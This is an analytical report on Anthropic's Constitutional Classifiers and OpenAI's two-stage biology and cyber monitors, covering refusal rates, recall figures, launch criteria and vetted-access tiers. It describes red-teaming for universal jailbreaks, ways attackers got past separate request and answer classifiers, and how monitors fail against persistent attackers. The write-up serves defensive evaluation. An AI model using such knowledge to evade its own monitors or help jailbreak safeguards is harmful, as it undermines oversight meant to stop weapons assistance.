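Anthropic can test its Constitutional Classifiers on real conversations with its Claude models, whereas makers of open guard models rarely see the traffic that adopters run them on. The classifiers mainly block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and Anthropic has published results for several versions since January 2025. The prototype refused 44% of traffic and a version described in January 2026 refused 0.05%, but the versions covered different subjects and Anthropic measured them in different ways.

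### A prototype that refused 44% of traffic

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025, *Constitutional Classifiers*) named the classifiers after the "constitution" they wrote to train them, a plain-language list of the kinds of content to block and the kinds to allow, such as explanations of high-school chemistry. A language model then generated example requests and answers of both kinds, which became the training data. One classifier read the user's request. Another scored the answer as the model wrote it, so the system could stop an answer partway.

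The main aim was to prevent universal jailbreaks. Sharma and colleagues reasoned that a novice trying to make a weapon would need detailed, correct answers to many questions and could not tell whether an answer was wrong. They therefore gave red-teamers ten CBRN questions and offered up to $15,000 for a method that got the model to answer all of them. Of the 405 people invited, about 183 actively participated, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total. The often-quoted figure of over 3,000 hours is the low end of the uncertainty range.

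An answer counted as a success if it had at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer. None of the participants' 113 reports succeeded on all ten questions. When an answer had to match the unguarded model's level of detail, no participant succeeded on more than six questions, even with all of their reports combined.

One report seemed to succeed at first, because a software error let through up to 128 more word fragments after the classifier had flagged an answer. Sharma and colleagues did not count this against the classifier. An attacker would not care whether the classifier or the software around it failed, so a launch criterion should apply to the whole system that users interact with.

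The prototype refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. At that rate, the hypothetical service described earlier would refuse 4.4 million requests a day, almost all of them harmless. Sharma and colleagues had deliberately put robustness first and called the refusal rate impractical. The high refusal rate also limits what the red-teaming showed, because a system is easier to defend the more it refuses.

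Sharma and colleagues also estimated what the result might mean for a process with many steps. They assumed that an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, based on the best participant's six answers out of ten. The chance of getting detailed answers for all ten steps of a process is then 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. They offered this only as an illustration. It treats the steps as independent, which they would not be for someone with a universal jailbreak.

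### Reducing the refusals

Sharma and colleagues then added many more kinds of harmless content to the constitution, reset the thresholds and trained the classifiers on more varied data. The improved CBRN version refused about 1.74% of production traffic. When the researchers replayed a sample of the red-teaming prompts, it also let fewer attacks through than the prototype. But the red-teamers had written those prompts to attack the prototype, and might have found other weaknesses in the new version.

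The best-known figure, an increase of 0.38 percentage points in refusals, comes from a narrower version of the classifiers that covered only chemical weapons. In the random sample of 5,000 conversations used to measure it, that is about 19 extra refusals. If the classifiers caused exactly those 19, the 95% confidence interval for the increase is about 0.23 to 0.59 percentage points. The narrower version blocked more than 95% of jailbreak attempts of kinds left out of its training data, compared with 14% for the model alone, and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

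The fall from 44% to 0.38 points is therefore due partly to better methods and partly to a narrower subject. The fall from 44% to 1.74% is a fairer measure of the improvement, since both versions covered CBRN weapons.

Sharma and colleagues set the thresholds for the chemical-weapons version much as the Neyman-Pearson method would. They tried combinations of thresholds for the two classifiers and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks within three limits on false positives:

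- an increase of at most 0.5 percentage points on WildChat conversations with several turns
- a rate of at most 5% on single WildChat requests
- an increase of at most 5 percentage points on OR-Bench, a collection of harmless prompts that models tend to refuse.

The false-positive limits had numbers, but there was no minimum for recall.

### Why Anthropic chose a qualitative standard

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with a version of these classifiers. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* sets out the safeguards that more dangerous models require. One set, AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), is for models that might significantly help people with a basic scientific education to obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Version 2.2 of the policy allowed Anthropic to deploy a model that had crossed this threshold once the required safeguards were in place.

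The policy required safeguards that made Anthropic "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the model, so the company had to decide how much robustness was enough. Anthropic wrote in its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), a redacted version of an internal document, that it was "difficult to identify a quantitative or precise target". Nobody had established how likely AI was to help someone deploy such a weapon, and there were no solid real-world statistics from which to estimate it. Without that estimate, Anthropic could not calculate how much harm a given safeguard would prevent.

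Anthropic therefore set out to identify the most likely ways in which AI could help someone obtain and use a CBRN weapon, and to put "significant obstacles" in the way. When it wrote the policy, almost anyone could find and use a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic took the standard to mean that this should no longer be true.

Anthropic conceded that others might read its policy more strictly, as requiring it to guard against every path to harm, including unlikely ones that are much harder to block, or as requiring safeguards that were 100% effective against the threats it had identified. It answered that the policy did not require this, and that its rules on monitoring and rapid repair made sense only if some attacks were expected to succeed. It added that the policy called for "proportional" and "iterative" measures, and that the drawbacks of extreme restrictions could outweigh their benefits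 and divert effort from reducing other risks.

These are good reasons to reject perfection as a target, but a developer could still set a lower one. Without harm statistics, it can't derive a target from its risk tolerance, as Clymer and colleagues tried to do with expert estimates, but it can still set one for something measurable, such as the hours a skilled team needs to find a universal jailbreak. The number would be partly arbitrary, and the hours depend on who is attacking and how well they are paid. Still, a system could fail to reach 40 hours, whereas a company that has promised "significant obstacles" decides what counts as significant after seeing the results.

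Anthropic's own policy pointed towards measurable targets. It gave "achieving a high overall recall rate" as an example of layered defences, but did not specify a rate. It also required the company to specify in advance what evidence would show that the system was operating within the accepted range of risk. In the public report, Anthropic did this by listing things to monitor, such as the public availability of jailbreaks and the number of active red-teamers. It wrote that it might strengthen its defences if there were "excessive public exploits", but not how many would be excessive. If a change might materially weaken Anthropic's case, the officer responsible for the policy had 30 days to investigate and act. The unredacted report may contain numbers missing from the public one.

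The standard also depends on who the attacker is. Anthropic assumed that non-experts would need help with dozens of questions over weeks or months. It provisionally excluded from its main analysis anyone who could get enough help in a short time, although it said it could not be confident about how likely such cases were.

### What the release candidate blocked

Much of Anthropic's evidence came from systems it did not release. In a public challenge, it invited anyone to try to get eight questions about chemical weapons past an earlier set of classifiers. Of the 339 people who succeeded on the first question, four succeeded on all eight. Each of the four needed at least an estimated 33 hours, and the average was 50.

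The answers participants extracted were usually worse than an unguarded model's. Across the eight questions, passing answers averaged 4.8 on the grading scale and unguarded answers averaged 7.0, though passing answers scored slightly higher on one question. Part of the gap exists because, under the challenge's rules, participants moved on as soon as they passed a question.

The classifiers in production were smaller than those in the challenge and had a lower false-positive target. Anthropic warned that they might therefore be less robust than the challenge suggested. The strongest evidence of robustness came from systems that refused more than the product could, so Anthropic needed separate tests of the release candidate:

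| Test | Share blocked |
|---|---|
| WMDP, a benchmark of knowledge related to weapons | 64.6% |
| Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) | 72.3% |
| Requests from an internal trial of planning a biological attack | 100% |
| About 10,000 altered versions of 25 harmful biology questions | 99.7% |
| Attacks that had worked, from bug-bounty testing of an early version | 98.3% (93.1% for the earlier red-teamed system) |

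Anthropic counted an item as blocked if the classifiers stopped either the prompt or the answer. It did not aim to block every item in WMDP or VCT, because their makers had left out the most hazardous questions for safety reasons. A classifier that blocked everything in them would also block a lot of legitimate biology. The two results are therefore hard to interpret as recall, since the 35.4% of WMDP items that got through may include both harmless items and misses.

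The classifiers blocked 99.7% of about 10,000 test items, letting roughly 30 through. All the items were versions of the same 25 questions, so the result is less precise than the sample size suggests. The test is good evidence of whether known alterations could fool the classifiers, but much weaker evidence of whether the classifiers covered every subject a real attacker might ask about. Even a perfect score on 25 independent questions would only support the claim that recall is above about 89%.

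On the bug-bounty attacks, misses fell from 6.9% for the earlier system to 1.7%, which is encouraging for a system meant to refuse less. However, these attacks were developed against an early version, and people attacking the release candidate directly would probably have done better. Anthropic also published no false-positive rate for the release candidate on ordinary traffic, so outsiders could not tell how many harmless requests it refused while achieving its high blocking rates.

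### Retraining on new attacks

Anthropic's case relied on repairing the classifiers quickly as well as on making them hard to beat. To test the repair process, Anthropic split about 16,000 prompts from the red-teaming by Sharma and colleagues into an older and a newer half. It then retrained the classifier on variations of the older attacks written by a language model. The attack success rate on the newer half fell from 11% to 0.53%.

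Splitting by date is better than testing on the same attacks again, because it imitates the order in which a developer would see attacks. But the same people may have attacked the system in both periods, and participants could revise and resubmit a report, so the newer half may contain refinements of attacks in the older half. In later work, Cunningham and colleagues avoided this problem by testing only on attacks from red-teamers whose attempts they had not used in training.

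The repair raised the false-positive rate from 17.9% to 21.5% on the biology questions in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Few users ask questions like these, so the effect on ordinary traffic was probably much smaller, but biologists would notice it. Anthropic thought it could offset the increase by generating more examples of harmless advanced biology. Without an offset, five updates that each raised the rate by the same amount would double it.

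Retraining took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluation another hour or two, but deploying a new classifier could take days. Anthropic expected such adjustments to often take one to ten days in total, while fixing a fundamental weakness exposed by an attack might take weeks or months.

### One day in five to ten

The closest thing to a numerical target in the report is Anthropic's forecast that a highly effective universal jailbreak would be publicly available on "1 day out of 5–10, or less", which is at most 37 to 73 days a year. By publicly available, Anthropic meant that an ordinary internet search would find it.

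Anthropic did not show how it arrived at this range. If each public jailbreak lasts D days before Anthropic blocks it, a new one appears every G days, and no two overlap, then one is available D / G of the time. If Anthropic takes three days to block each jailbreak, the forecast holds as long as new ones appear no more than once every 15 to 30 days. If it takes ten days, new ones can appear no more than once every 50 to 100 days.

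Successful participants in the public challenge had needed an average of 50 hours, a little more than a working week. Public jailbreaks would therefore stay rare only if few skilled people looked for them, if those who succeeded reported them privately, or if each repair also blocked related methods. Anthropic had some grounds to expect all three. Its classifiers covered a narrow range of subjects that most people have no reason to ask about, and it paid up to $26,000 for a universal jailbreak. Earlier experiments had suggested that training against one category of attack helps against others.

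One day in ten is more reassuring if an attacker needs weeks of help than if they need only a day. Someone who needed steady guidance for six weeks would have an effective public jailbreak for only about four to eight days. An attacker who could ask everything in one day would just have to wait. If each day had an independent 10% chance, the probability of at least one suitable day in a month would be 96%. Real jailbreaks would last for several days at a time, which makes long gaps more likely, but waiting would still usually work. The forecast therefore gives little reassurance about the short interactions that Anthropic had left out of its main analysis.

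Even a working jailbreak may not give an attacker the model's full abilities. Anthropic ran a trial with 24 novices, who had up to 16 hours to plan how to acquire an infectious virus. Eight had only the internet, eight had an unguarded model, and eight had the protected model with a jailbreak written by an expert. The jailbreak group did about as well as the internet group, and the group with the unguarded model did significantly better than both. The jailbreak group had three days instead of two because of technical problems, so lack of time is unlikely to explain its result. With eight people in each group, the trial could have missed a moderate benefit from the jailbroken model. Anthropic also warned against assuming that other jailbreaks would degrade the model's answers as much.

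The forecast could have served as a launch criterion for the period after release. It implies at most 9 to 18 days with an effective public jailbreak in any 90 days. Anthropic could count those days through its bug bounty and the firms it pays to watch online forums. The company wrote that it would "consider costly remediations" if jailbreaks were available far more often than it expected. If it had named the number of days that would trigger them, outsiders could have checked whether the safeguards still met their standard.

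### Constitutional Classifiers++

The next generation, which Cunningham and colleagues described in January 2026, addressed a weakness of the separate classifiers. Attackers had found ways to get harmful answers that looked harmless unless read alongside the request. A single classifier that read both was more robust, but it increased the compute needed for the safeguards by 50%.

To reduce the compute required, Cunningham and colleagues built a two-stage monitor. At first, a small language model screened all traffic and passed about 10% of it to a larger one. In the final version, a probe does the screening with almost no extra compute and passes on about 5.5%. For this traffic, the system combines the scores of the probe and the larger classifier, because the two tend to make different mistakes. The probe's score gets 55% of the weight and the classifier's gets 45%.

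| System | Computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for request and answer | 100% | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% |
| One classifier for both | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage monitor | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two-stage monitor with probe | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

Anthropic estimates that the final version adds about 1% to the cost of running a large model such as Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7% for the chemical-weapons classifiers of 2025.

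The new system refused 0.05% of production traffic, about 32% less than the 0.073% that Cunningham and colleagues measured with their own CBRN version of the older design. Even these two figures come from different periods and different Claude models. Anthropic's summary reported an "87% drop", which overstates the improvement because it compares 0.05% with the 0.38 percentage points that Sharma and colleagues had measured for a chemical-weapons version, using a small sample.

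The final system also refused more than the two versions before it. In an earlier abstract, Cunningham and colleagues had already called the two-stage monitor without the probe "production-grade", with refusals of 0.036%. The final version needs about an eighth as much compute, and red-teamers found vulnerabilities in it less often, so a slightly higher refusal rate may well have been worth accepting. But without a defined criterion, the meaning of a phrase like "production-grade" can shift, as it did between the two abstracts.

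Anthropic's summary describes the 0.05% as refusals of "harmless queries", but the paper's figure includes all refused queries. If one query in 10,000 were harmful and the system refused every harmful one, a fifth of the refusals would be correct.

Cunningham and colleagues measured the rate in a shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic throughout December 2025. In a shadow deployment, a classifier scores real traffic without affecting what users see. This lets a developer check a false-positive limit before launch without guessing what ordinary users will ask. It is much less informative about recall, since few people try to get past a classifier that isn't blocking them.

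To test robustness, Cunningham and colleagues again relied on red-teamers, who spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system. The researchers defined a high-risk vulnerability as an attack that got the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The red-teamers found one, after 30 hours of work, and none that worked on all eight questions.

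This was the lowest discovery rate of the four systems, but one discovery is very little evidence. If the final system and the original design were equally vulnerable per query, and queries were independent, there would be about a 15% chance of finding at most one of the two systems' 14 combined vulnerabilities in the final system. Cunningham and colleagues also replaced four of the eight questions and changed the rewards between the tests. The results therefore only suggest that the final system is more robust, though there is strong evidence that it needs far less compute.

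Whether red-teaming finds a universal jailbreak also depends on who is searching. Nobody in the bounty programme found one for the two-stage monitor without the probe, but Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that experts outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools. A criterion based on red-teaming should therefore specify the attackers' skill and tools as well as their hours.

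### Broader blocking and fallback in 2026

After reducing refusals to 0.05%, Anthropic chose to block much more again when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, because it considered the model's abilities in biology and cybersecurity dangerous enough to need wider coverage. It tuned the safeguards conservatively so that it could release the model sooner, and said they would sometimes catch harmless requests. The classifiers intervened in less than 5% of sessions on average.

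This figure is not comparable with 0.05% of queries, because one flag can affect a whole session. If a session had 20 requests and flags were independent, 5% of sessions would correspond to about 0.26% of requests. The classifiers also covered cybersecurity, attempts to copy the model's abilities, and most requests about biology and chemistry. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Zvi Mowshowitz described the range of biology questions affected as "sometimes comically" broad.

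This was tolerable because a flag no longer led to a refusal. Instead, Fable 5 passed the request to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, and told the user. A false flag therefore counts for less in the cost formula, which justifies a lower threshold. But a correct flag also prevents less harm, because the person making a dangerous request still gets whatever help the weaker model's safeguards allow. The classifier protects only against the additional help that the stronger model could give.

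Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains the decision in more detail. The company launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, knowing this would frustrate legitimate users. Refining the classifier first would have delayed the model by weeks or months for everyone, including people with no interest in biology. This is close to removing a feature so that a product can launch before its classifier meets the target.

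By August, Anthropic had rewritten the constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted experts and retrained the classifier. In its tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. Anthropic checked that the new classifier would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use requests, but did not report recall before or after the change. Some of that drop could in principle come from harmful requests that the classifier now misses. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Claude Opus 5.

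The trade-off was similar for Claude Fable 5.1, released in September. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) says the company chose "a wider safety margin" for cybersecurity because the new model was more capable. Anthropic expected fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch but more than Opus 5 had. The classifiers reached the top of the scale for recall on Anthropic's test of harmful cyber requests, so that test can no longer measure further improvement. They also flagged all of Anthropic's tests of cyber ability so consistently that Fable 5.1 performed almost exactly like Opus 4.8, and Anthropic concluded that the release gave attackers no more help than the older model did. That conclusion holds only if attackers cannot bypass the classifiers, and Anthropic judged bypassing them extremely difficult but not impossible.

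Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. It kept the biological safeguards it had used for Fable 5.

People whose legitimate work the classifiers block can apply for an exemption. In 2025 Anthropic vetted these users by hand, checking whether their organisation was legitimate, whether it followed Anthropic's policies and how well it protected its data. Anthropic's policy required other controls that gave equivalent assurance, such as monitoring and secure access. By 2026 the exemptions had become separate products. Claude Mythos 5.1 is the same model as Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards, available directly only to vetted people and organisations. These exemptions reduce the harm from false positives for the specialists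 most affected, but each one also creates an account that an attacker could steal or obtain by deception.

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy during the same period. Version 3.0, published in February 2026, separated Anthropic's commitments from its recommendations for the industry, according to AI Productivity's *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap*. ConductAtlas' *Provision record* quotes the version dated 14 August 2026, in which Anthropic commits to updating its classifiers regularly, using data from monitoring, incidents, the bug bounty and red-teaming. Regular updates suit a changing threat, but Anthropic could keep that commitment even if each update lowered recall.

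## OpenAI's two-stage monitors for biology and cyber requests

OpenAI introduced a two-stage monitor with ChatGPT agent in July 2025 to block help with biological weapons, six months before Cunningham and colleagues described Anthropic's. It added one for cyberattacks in February 2026. OpenAI published recall figures for both, but it did not publish a minimum recall that either monitor as a whole had to reach before launch.

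### The capability rating comes first

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework governs the launch of models that might contribute to severe harm. The company tests its models' capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, and compares the results with two thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but this standard doesn't specify an error rate. Staff describe the safeguards in an internal report, and a committee called the Safety Advisory Group judges whether they are sufficient.

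In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could do this, but treated it as High as a precaution.

The rating can matter more than any classifier's recall, because the framework does not require these safeguards for a model below High. OpenAI also treated GPT-5 as High in August 2025, but concluded in March 2026 that it had not reached the threshold, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026). It relied on a randomised trial in which novices attempted virology tasks in a real laboratory. Of those with access to AI models, 5.2% completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet. Pooled across tasks, novices were an estimated 1.42 times as successful with AI as without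 it. The 95% credible interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models may have reduced novices' success by about a quarter or more than doubled it. OpenAI found the trial compelling and also used it to justify a rating below High for GPT-5.4 mini, whose biology scores were close to GPT-5's. It kept the High rating for its more capable models.

### How the biology monitor works

OpenAI sorted sensitive biological content into three categories:

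- Weaponization is help that is unlikely to have any legitimate use, such as evading the checks on orders for synthetic DNA.
- High-risk dual-use content would help someone design, modify or spread a self-replicating biological agent, which vaccine researchers sometimes need to do too.
- Low-risk dual-use content consists of general explanations that would not directly enable laboratory work.

OpenAI trained ChatGPT agent to refuse all weaponization requests and never to give detailed, actionable help on dual-use topics. A two-stage monitor covers cases where that training fails. First, a fast topical classifier decides whether content is about biology. If it is, a slower reasoning model, called the reasoning monitor, decides which category the content belongs to, if any, and therefore whether the user may see it. The system runs on all ChatGPT agent traffic and checks users' messages, the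 agent's calls to outside tools and its final answers.

The topical classifier only has to identify a request's subject, which is easier than judging whether the request is dangerous. For example, it can flag a question about a pathogen as biology even if the question sounds innocent. But it also sends biologists' ordinary questions to the reasoning monitor, which then has to distinguish research from weapon-making on its own.

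### What the 96% and 84% measure

OpenAI tested the two models separately, on very different material:

| | Topical classifier | Reasoning monitor |
|---|---|---|
| What it looks for | Any biology | Weaponization and dual-use content that gives real help |
| Test set | Prompts and answers representative of real traffic | Deliberately hard cases |
| Labels | Synthetic | Assigned by biology experts |
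| Published minimum | 95% recall | None |
| Recall | 96.0% | 83.8% |
| Precision | 73.7% | 64.7% |
| F1 | 0.834 | 0.730 |

The two recalls multiply to about 80%, but this is not the share of dangerous content that the whole monitor catches, because the earlier two-stage calculation requires a different measurement for each stage.

The 96.0% is the share of all biology content that the topical classifier recognises, and most of that content is presumably harmless. If 1% of it were dangerous, the 4% that the classifier misses could include all of the dangerous content or none of it. The 83.8% comes from a set of hard cases that OpenAI assembled, not from a sample of what the topical classifier had passed on. Some were jailbreaks that had fooled an earlier version of the reasoning monitor, and others were on the border between high-risk and low-risk dual use. The reasoning monitor would probably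 do better on straightforward dangerous requests, but it might do worse on new attacks, particularly if OpenAI had used the old jailbreaks to improve it. The retest of Operator's monitor has the same problem. The system also has several chances to block dangerous content in each conversation, since it can block an answer after missing the request that led to it. The true joint recall could therefore be well above or below 80%.

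The topical classifier's precision is informative because its test set resembled real traffic. If 2% of traffic were about biology, the classifier would send about 2.6% of all traffic to the reasoning monitor. The reasoning monitor's precision is as hard to interpret as GPT-4o's voice check's, because OpenAI did not publish what share of the hard cases were harmful. The reported precision implies a false-positive rate of 46% if half of those cases were harmful, but 11% if a fifth were.

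The 95% minimum is used to set the topical classifier's score threshold. It isn't a launch criterion, since any classifier can meet it by flagging more content. A false flag at this stage only uses some extra computing, but the reasoning monitor's false flags can stop a scientist's work, and its misses can let dangerous help through. OpenAI published no minimum against which to judge the reasoning monitor's 83.8% result.

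### What was supposed to catch the misses

OpenAI relied on several other safeguards. The model itself behaved safely on 87.9% of difficult prompts from red-teamers with relevant PhDs, and on 96.9% of a filtered sample of risky prompts resembling real traffic. If the model gives an unsafe answer to 12.1% of expert attacks and the reasoning monitor independently misses 16.2% of those answers, about 2% of the attacks succeed. If the same attacks fool both the model and the monitor, as many as 12.1% of them could succeed.

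FAR.AI, a research organisation that tested ChatGPT agent for 40 hours, similarly warned that its heavy reliance on monitoring was a potential single point of failure. FAR.AI found three partial vulnerabilities, each of which got past some layers of protection but not all. It still judged the agent more resistant to biological jailbreaks than comparable models it had tested.

Account bans are meant to stop persistent attackers. When OpenAI ran two days of red-team traffic through its enforcement process, every active red-teamer was sent to human review and banned. The result is encouraging, but a careful attacker would send far fewer suspicious requests than red-teamers, who attack constantly.

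OpenAI also set up a bug bounty and a team to fix newly discovered jailbreaks. Before launch, the UK AI Security Institute found seven universal attacks that worked on early versions of the product. OpenAI patched all seven, but when it published these results, it had not yet given the institute the updated system for further testing.

OpenAI justified the launch mainly by how long an attack would take. In its threat model, an attacker would have to question the model persistently for weeks or months, so even a modest daily chance of detection would add up. If enforcement had an independent 5% chance of catching an attacker each day, the chance of catching them within six weeks would be 88%. Like Anthropic's forecast about public jailbreaks, this argument gives little reassurance about attacks that need only a day or two of help.

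OpenAI cited a test on novices to address the risk that people might piece together dangerous knowledge from harmless-looking answers. On questions about one biological threat, novices scored 50.5% with ChatGPT agent and 44.7% without it. On questions about another, they scored 36.9% with it and 37.8% without it. OpenAI designed the study to detect only a large effect, so it could easily have missed a moderate one.

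### GPT-5 reused the monitor

Three weeks later, OpenAI used the same monitor for GPT-5. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reprints the recall and precision figures from ChatGPT agent and explains that the company did not test the monitor again because its underlying models had not changed. However, the traffic it monitored had changed. GPT-5 was OpenAI's first model with a High biology rating that outside developers could build into their own products, and OpenAI had trained it to give partial answers to risky questions that older models refused to answer. The recall measured for ChatGPT agent may therefore not hold for GPT-5.

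Some new evidence came from a red-teaming competition run by Gray Swan, in which participants made 28,367 attempts to get dangerous biological information from GPT-5 and submitted 277 high-quality jailbreaks. OpenAI sorted these into six groups and examined ten from each. The monitor would have blocked 58 of the 60, and the other two were harmless answers that had been misgraded. Catching all 58 harmful examples supports a recall above 95% if the examples are independent, but only above about 61% if just the six groups are.

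The AI Security Institute found one jailbreak that evaded every layer. OpenAI was still patching the jailbreak when it published the card, and argued that anyone developing such an attack would have triggered many flags and eventually a ban. That may be true of someone who develops a jailbreak from scratch, but it gives no protection against someone who copies a finished one.

### Why cyber requests are harder

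A security engineer who tests her company's network does much of the same work as an intruder. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *GPT-5.6* that, in programming generally, a request for defensive work can produce much of what an attacker needs. A topical classifier can't separate the engineer's requests from the intruder's, because both are about cybersecurity, and the text alone may not show who owns the network.

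GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model from February 2026, was the first that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. The company built a monitor with the same two stages. In the model's system card, OpenAI described setting the topical classifier's threshold for at least 90% recall, five points lower than for biology, and did not give its precision. The reasoning monitor looked for harmful actions, such as stealing data, and for high-risk dual-use work, such as developing complex exploits. OpenAI again tested it on hard cases:

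| Reasoning monitor | Recall | Precision | False flags per correct flag | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 83.8% | 64.7% | 0.5 | 0.73 |
| Cyber, users' prompts | 77.8% | 37.1% | 1.7 | 0.50 |
| Cyber, model's answers | 88.8% | 24.1% | 3.1 | 0.38 |

OpenAI published F1 for the biology monitor but not for the cyber monitor, so the last two F1 scores are calculated from the cyber monitor's recall and precision. The biology and cyber tests used different cases, which may explain part of the gap between the two monitors' scores. The check on answers has a lower F1 than the check on prompts, although it missed half as large a share of harmful content.

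OpenAI wrote that it had put safety first by accepting low precision in exchange for high recall. But it also listed low precision among the remaining risks, because false positives fill the review queue and can delay the discovery of real attackers. Low precision in a monitor whose flags go to human reviewers can therefore reduce safety as well as inconvenience users.

According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, the company at first sent some high-risk traffic to a weaker model, GPT-5.2. This made false flags less disruptive, and Anthropic later took the same approach with Fable 5. OpenAI expected the rerouting to affect a very small share of traffic. The monitor's flags also counted towards a running assessment of each account, which suits the threat because OpenAI considered the most serious cyberattacks to be long campaigns rather than single requests.

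### Six universal jailbreaks that did not delay the launch

Red-teamers spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks against the cyber reasoning monitor, using earlier models. They found six that worked on all six test requests and 14 that worked on at least four. In a separate exercise lasting 2,151 hours, they found 132 pieces of content that the monitor should have blocked but didn't. Recall can't be calculated from this number because OpenAI did not report how many attempts the monitor correctly blocked.

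The AI Security Institute developed its own universal jailbreak in about 10 hours. The jailbreak succeeded on 77.8% of a set of prohibited cyber requests, with up to 200 tries per request. The red-teamers had averaged about 230 hours for each complete universal jailbreak, but those jailbreaks had to work consistently on every test request.

These results are the strongest outside evidence that the published recall figures do not establish that the safeguards are sufficient. A monitor that catches 89% of harmful answers on a fixed test may catch almost none from a skilled attacker who can keep trying. OpenAI acknowledged that the reasoning monitor still needed hardening and observed that more skilled teams had found universal jailbreaks faster. It promised to fix the jailbreaks but concluded that they were "not blocking", meaning that they did not have to delay the launch, because of their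 nature and because the monitor was only one of several layers.

That reply is reasonable, because a person who gets past the monitor still has to get past the model's training, avoid a ban and carry out the attack. But OpenAI did not publish how many jailbreaks, or how few hours needed to find one, would have delayed the launch, so outsiders cannot tell what result would have changed the decision. With Clymer and colleagues' method, described earlier, OpenAI could have used the same red-teaming hours to estimate risk and compared the estimate with a limit set beforehand.

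### Fewer figures, then a new kind of classifier

GPT-5.4 Thinking followed in March 2026. Its system card refers readers to the GPT-5 card for biology and describes the two-stage cyber monitor without giving its recall or precision, although OpenAI had changed what happened after a flag. The company stopped sending users to a weaker model and began blocking individual messages, but only for customers whose data it had agreed not to retain and who had not joined its programme for vetted security users. Where it did retain data, OpenAI continued to monitor use and act against malicious accounts afterwards. This split makes sense because a company can't investigate a conversation later if it has not kept it. But a recall figure for the classifier would no longer show what share of harmful requests OpenAI stopped, because some flags led to a block and others to a later review.

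In July 2026, OpenAI added activation classifiers for the GPT-5.6 models. Like Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini, they look for signs of harm in a model's activations, the numbers it uses to represent text internally. They monitor the two larger models, Sol and Terra, as each model writes an answer. According to NeuralTrust, a company that sells AI security products, the system pauses the answer when a classifier detects a likely problem, and a separate check decides whether to block it or let it continue.

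A false alarm from the activation classifier may only make the user wait briefly, so OpenAI can set its threshold low. The classifier can also catch harmful content that the topical classifier missed. If the topical classifier missed 10% of harmful cyber answers and the activation classifier independently missed 20%, only 2% would escape both. The separate check could still let through some of the harmful answers it receives.

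OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) states that Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models. That figure does not establish a gain in recall. Suppose the older safeguards blocked 100 requests a day, of which 40 were harmful, and those 40 were 80% of all harmful requests. The traffic would then contain only 50 harmful requests, so if the new safeguards blocked 1,000 requests from it, at most 50 of those blocks would be correct, a precision of at most 5%. Part of the increase probably comes from blocking in more places or covering more kinds of request. OpenAI acknowledged that the stricter safeguards could get in the way of harmless users, and let people in ChatGPT and its coding product retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model.

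The company also spent more than 700,000 GPU hours searching automatically for universal jailbreaks, and planned to continue after launch. The GPT-5.6 card describes severe harm as a chain of steps, with safeguards along the whole chain. Mowshowitz thought this was probably why the overlap between defensive and offensive requests had not been a problem in practice.

### Different strictness for vetted users

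The reasoning monitors assign content to a category, so OpenAI can vary which categories it blocks for different users without retraining anything. Under its plan for biology, for example, vetted researchers would get detailed answers to dual-use questions, and the system would still block weaponization for everyone.

The earlier cost formula shows why this can be sensible. Suppose a wrongly blocked request costs a security team $50 and a miss costs $5,000 on average. Blocking is then worthwhile when a request is at least 1% likely to be malicious. Suppose also that a flag multiplies the odds of malice by 20. If one in 100 cyber requests from the general public is malicious, a flagged one has a 17% chance of being malicious, and the system should block it. If one in 10,000 requests from vetted users is malicious, a flagged one has a 0.2% chance, and the system should let it through.

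OpenAI introduced its Trusted Access for Cyber programme with GPT-5.3-Codex and has since added less restricted models:

| Access | What the user gets |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex, ordinary account | High-risk dual-use help by default, with monitoring; frequent users must verify their identity |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, Trusted Access for Cyber | Continued high-risk dual-use help; OpenAI can withdraw it from people who often seek harmful actions |
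| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | The general model without the system-level cyber safeguards |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | A model trained to refuse less, for checking exploits and advanced vulnerability research |

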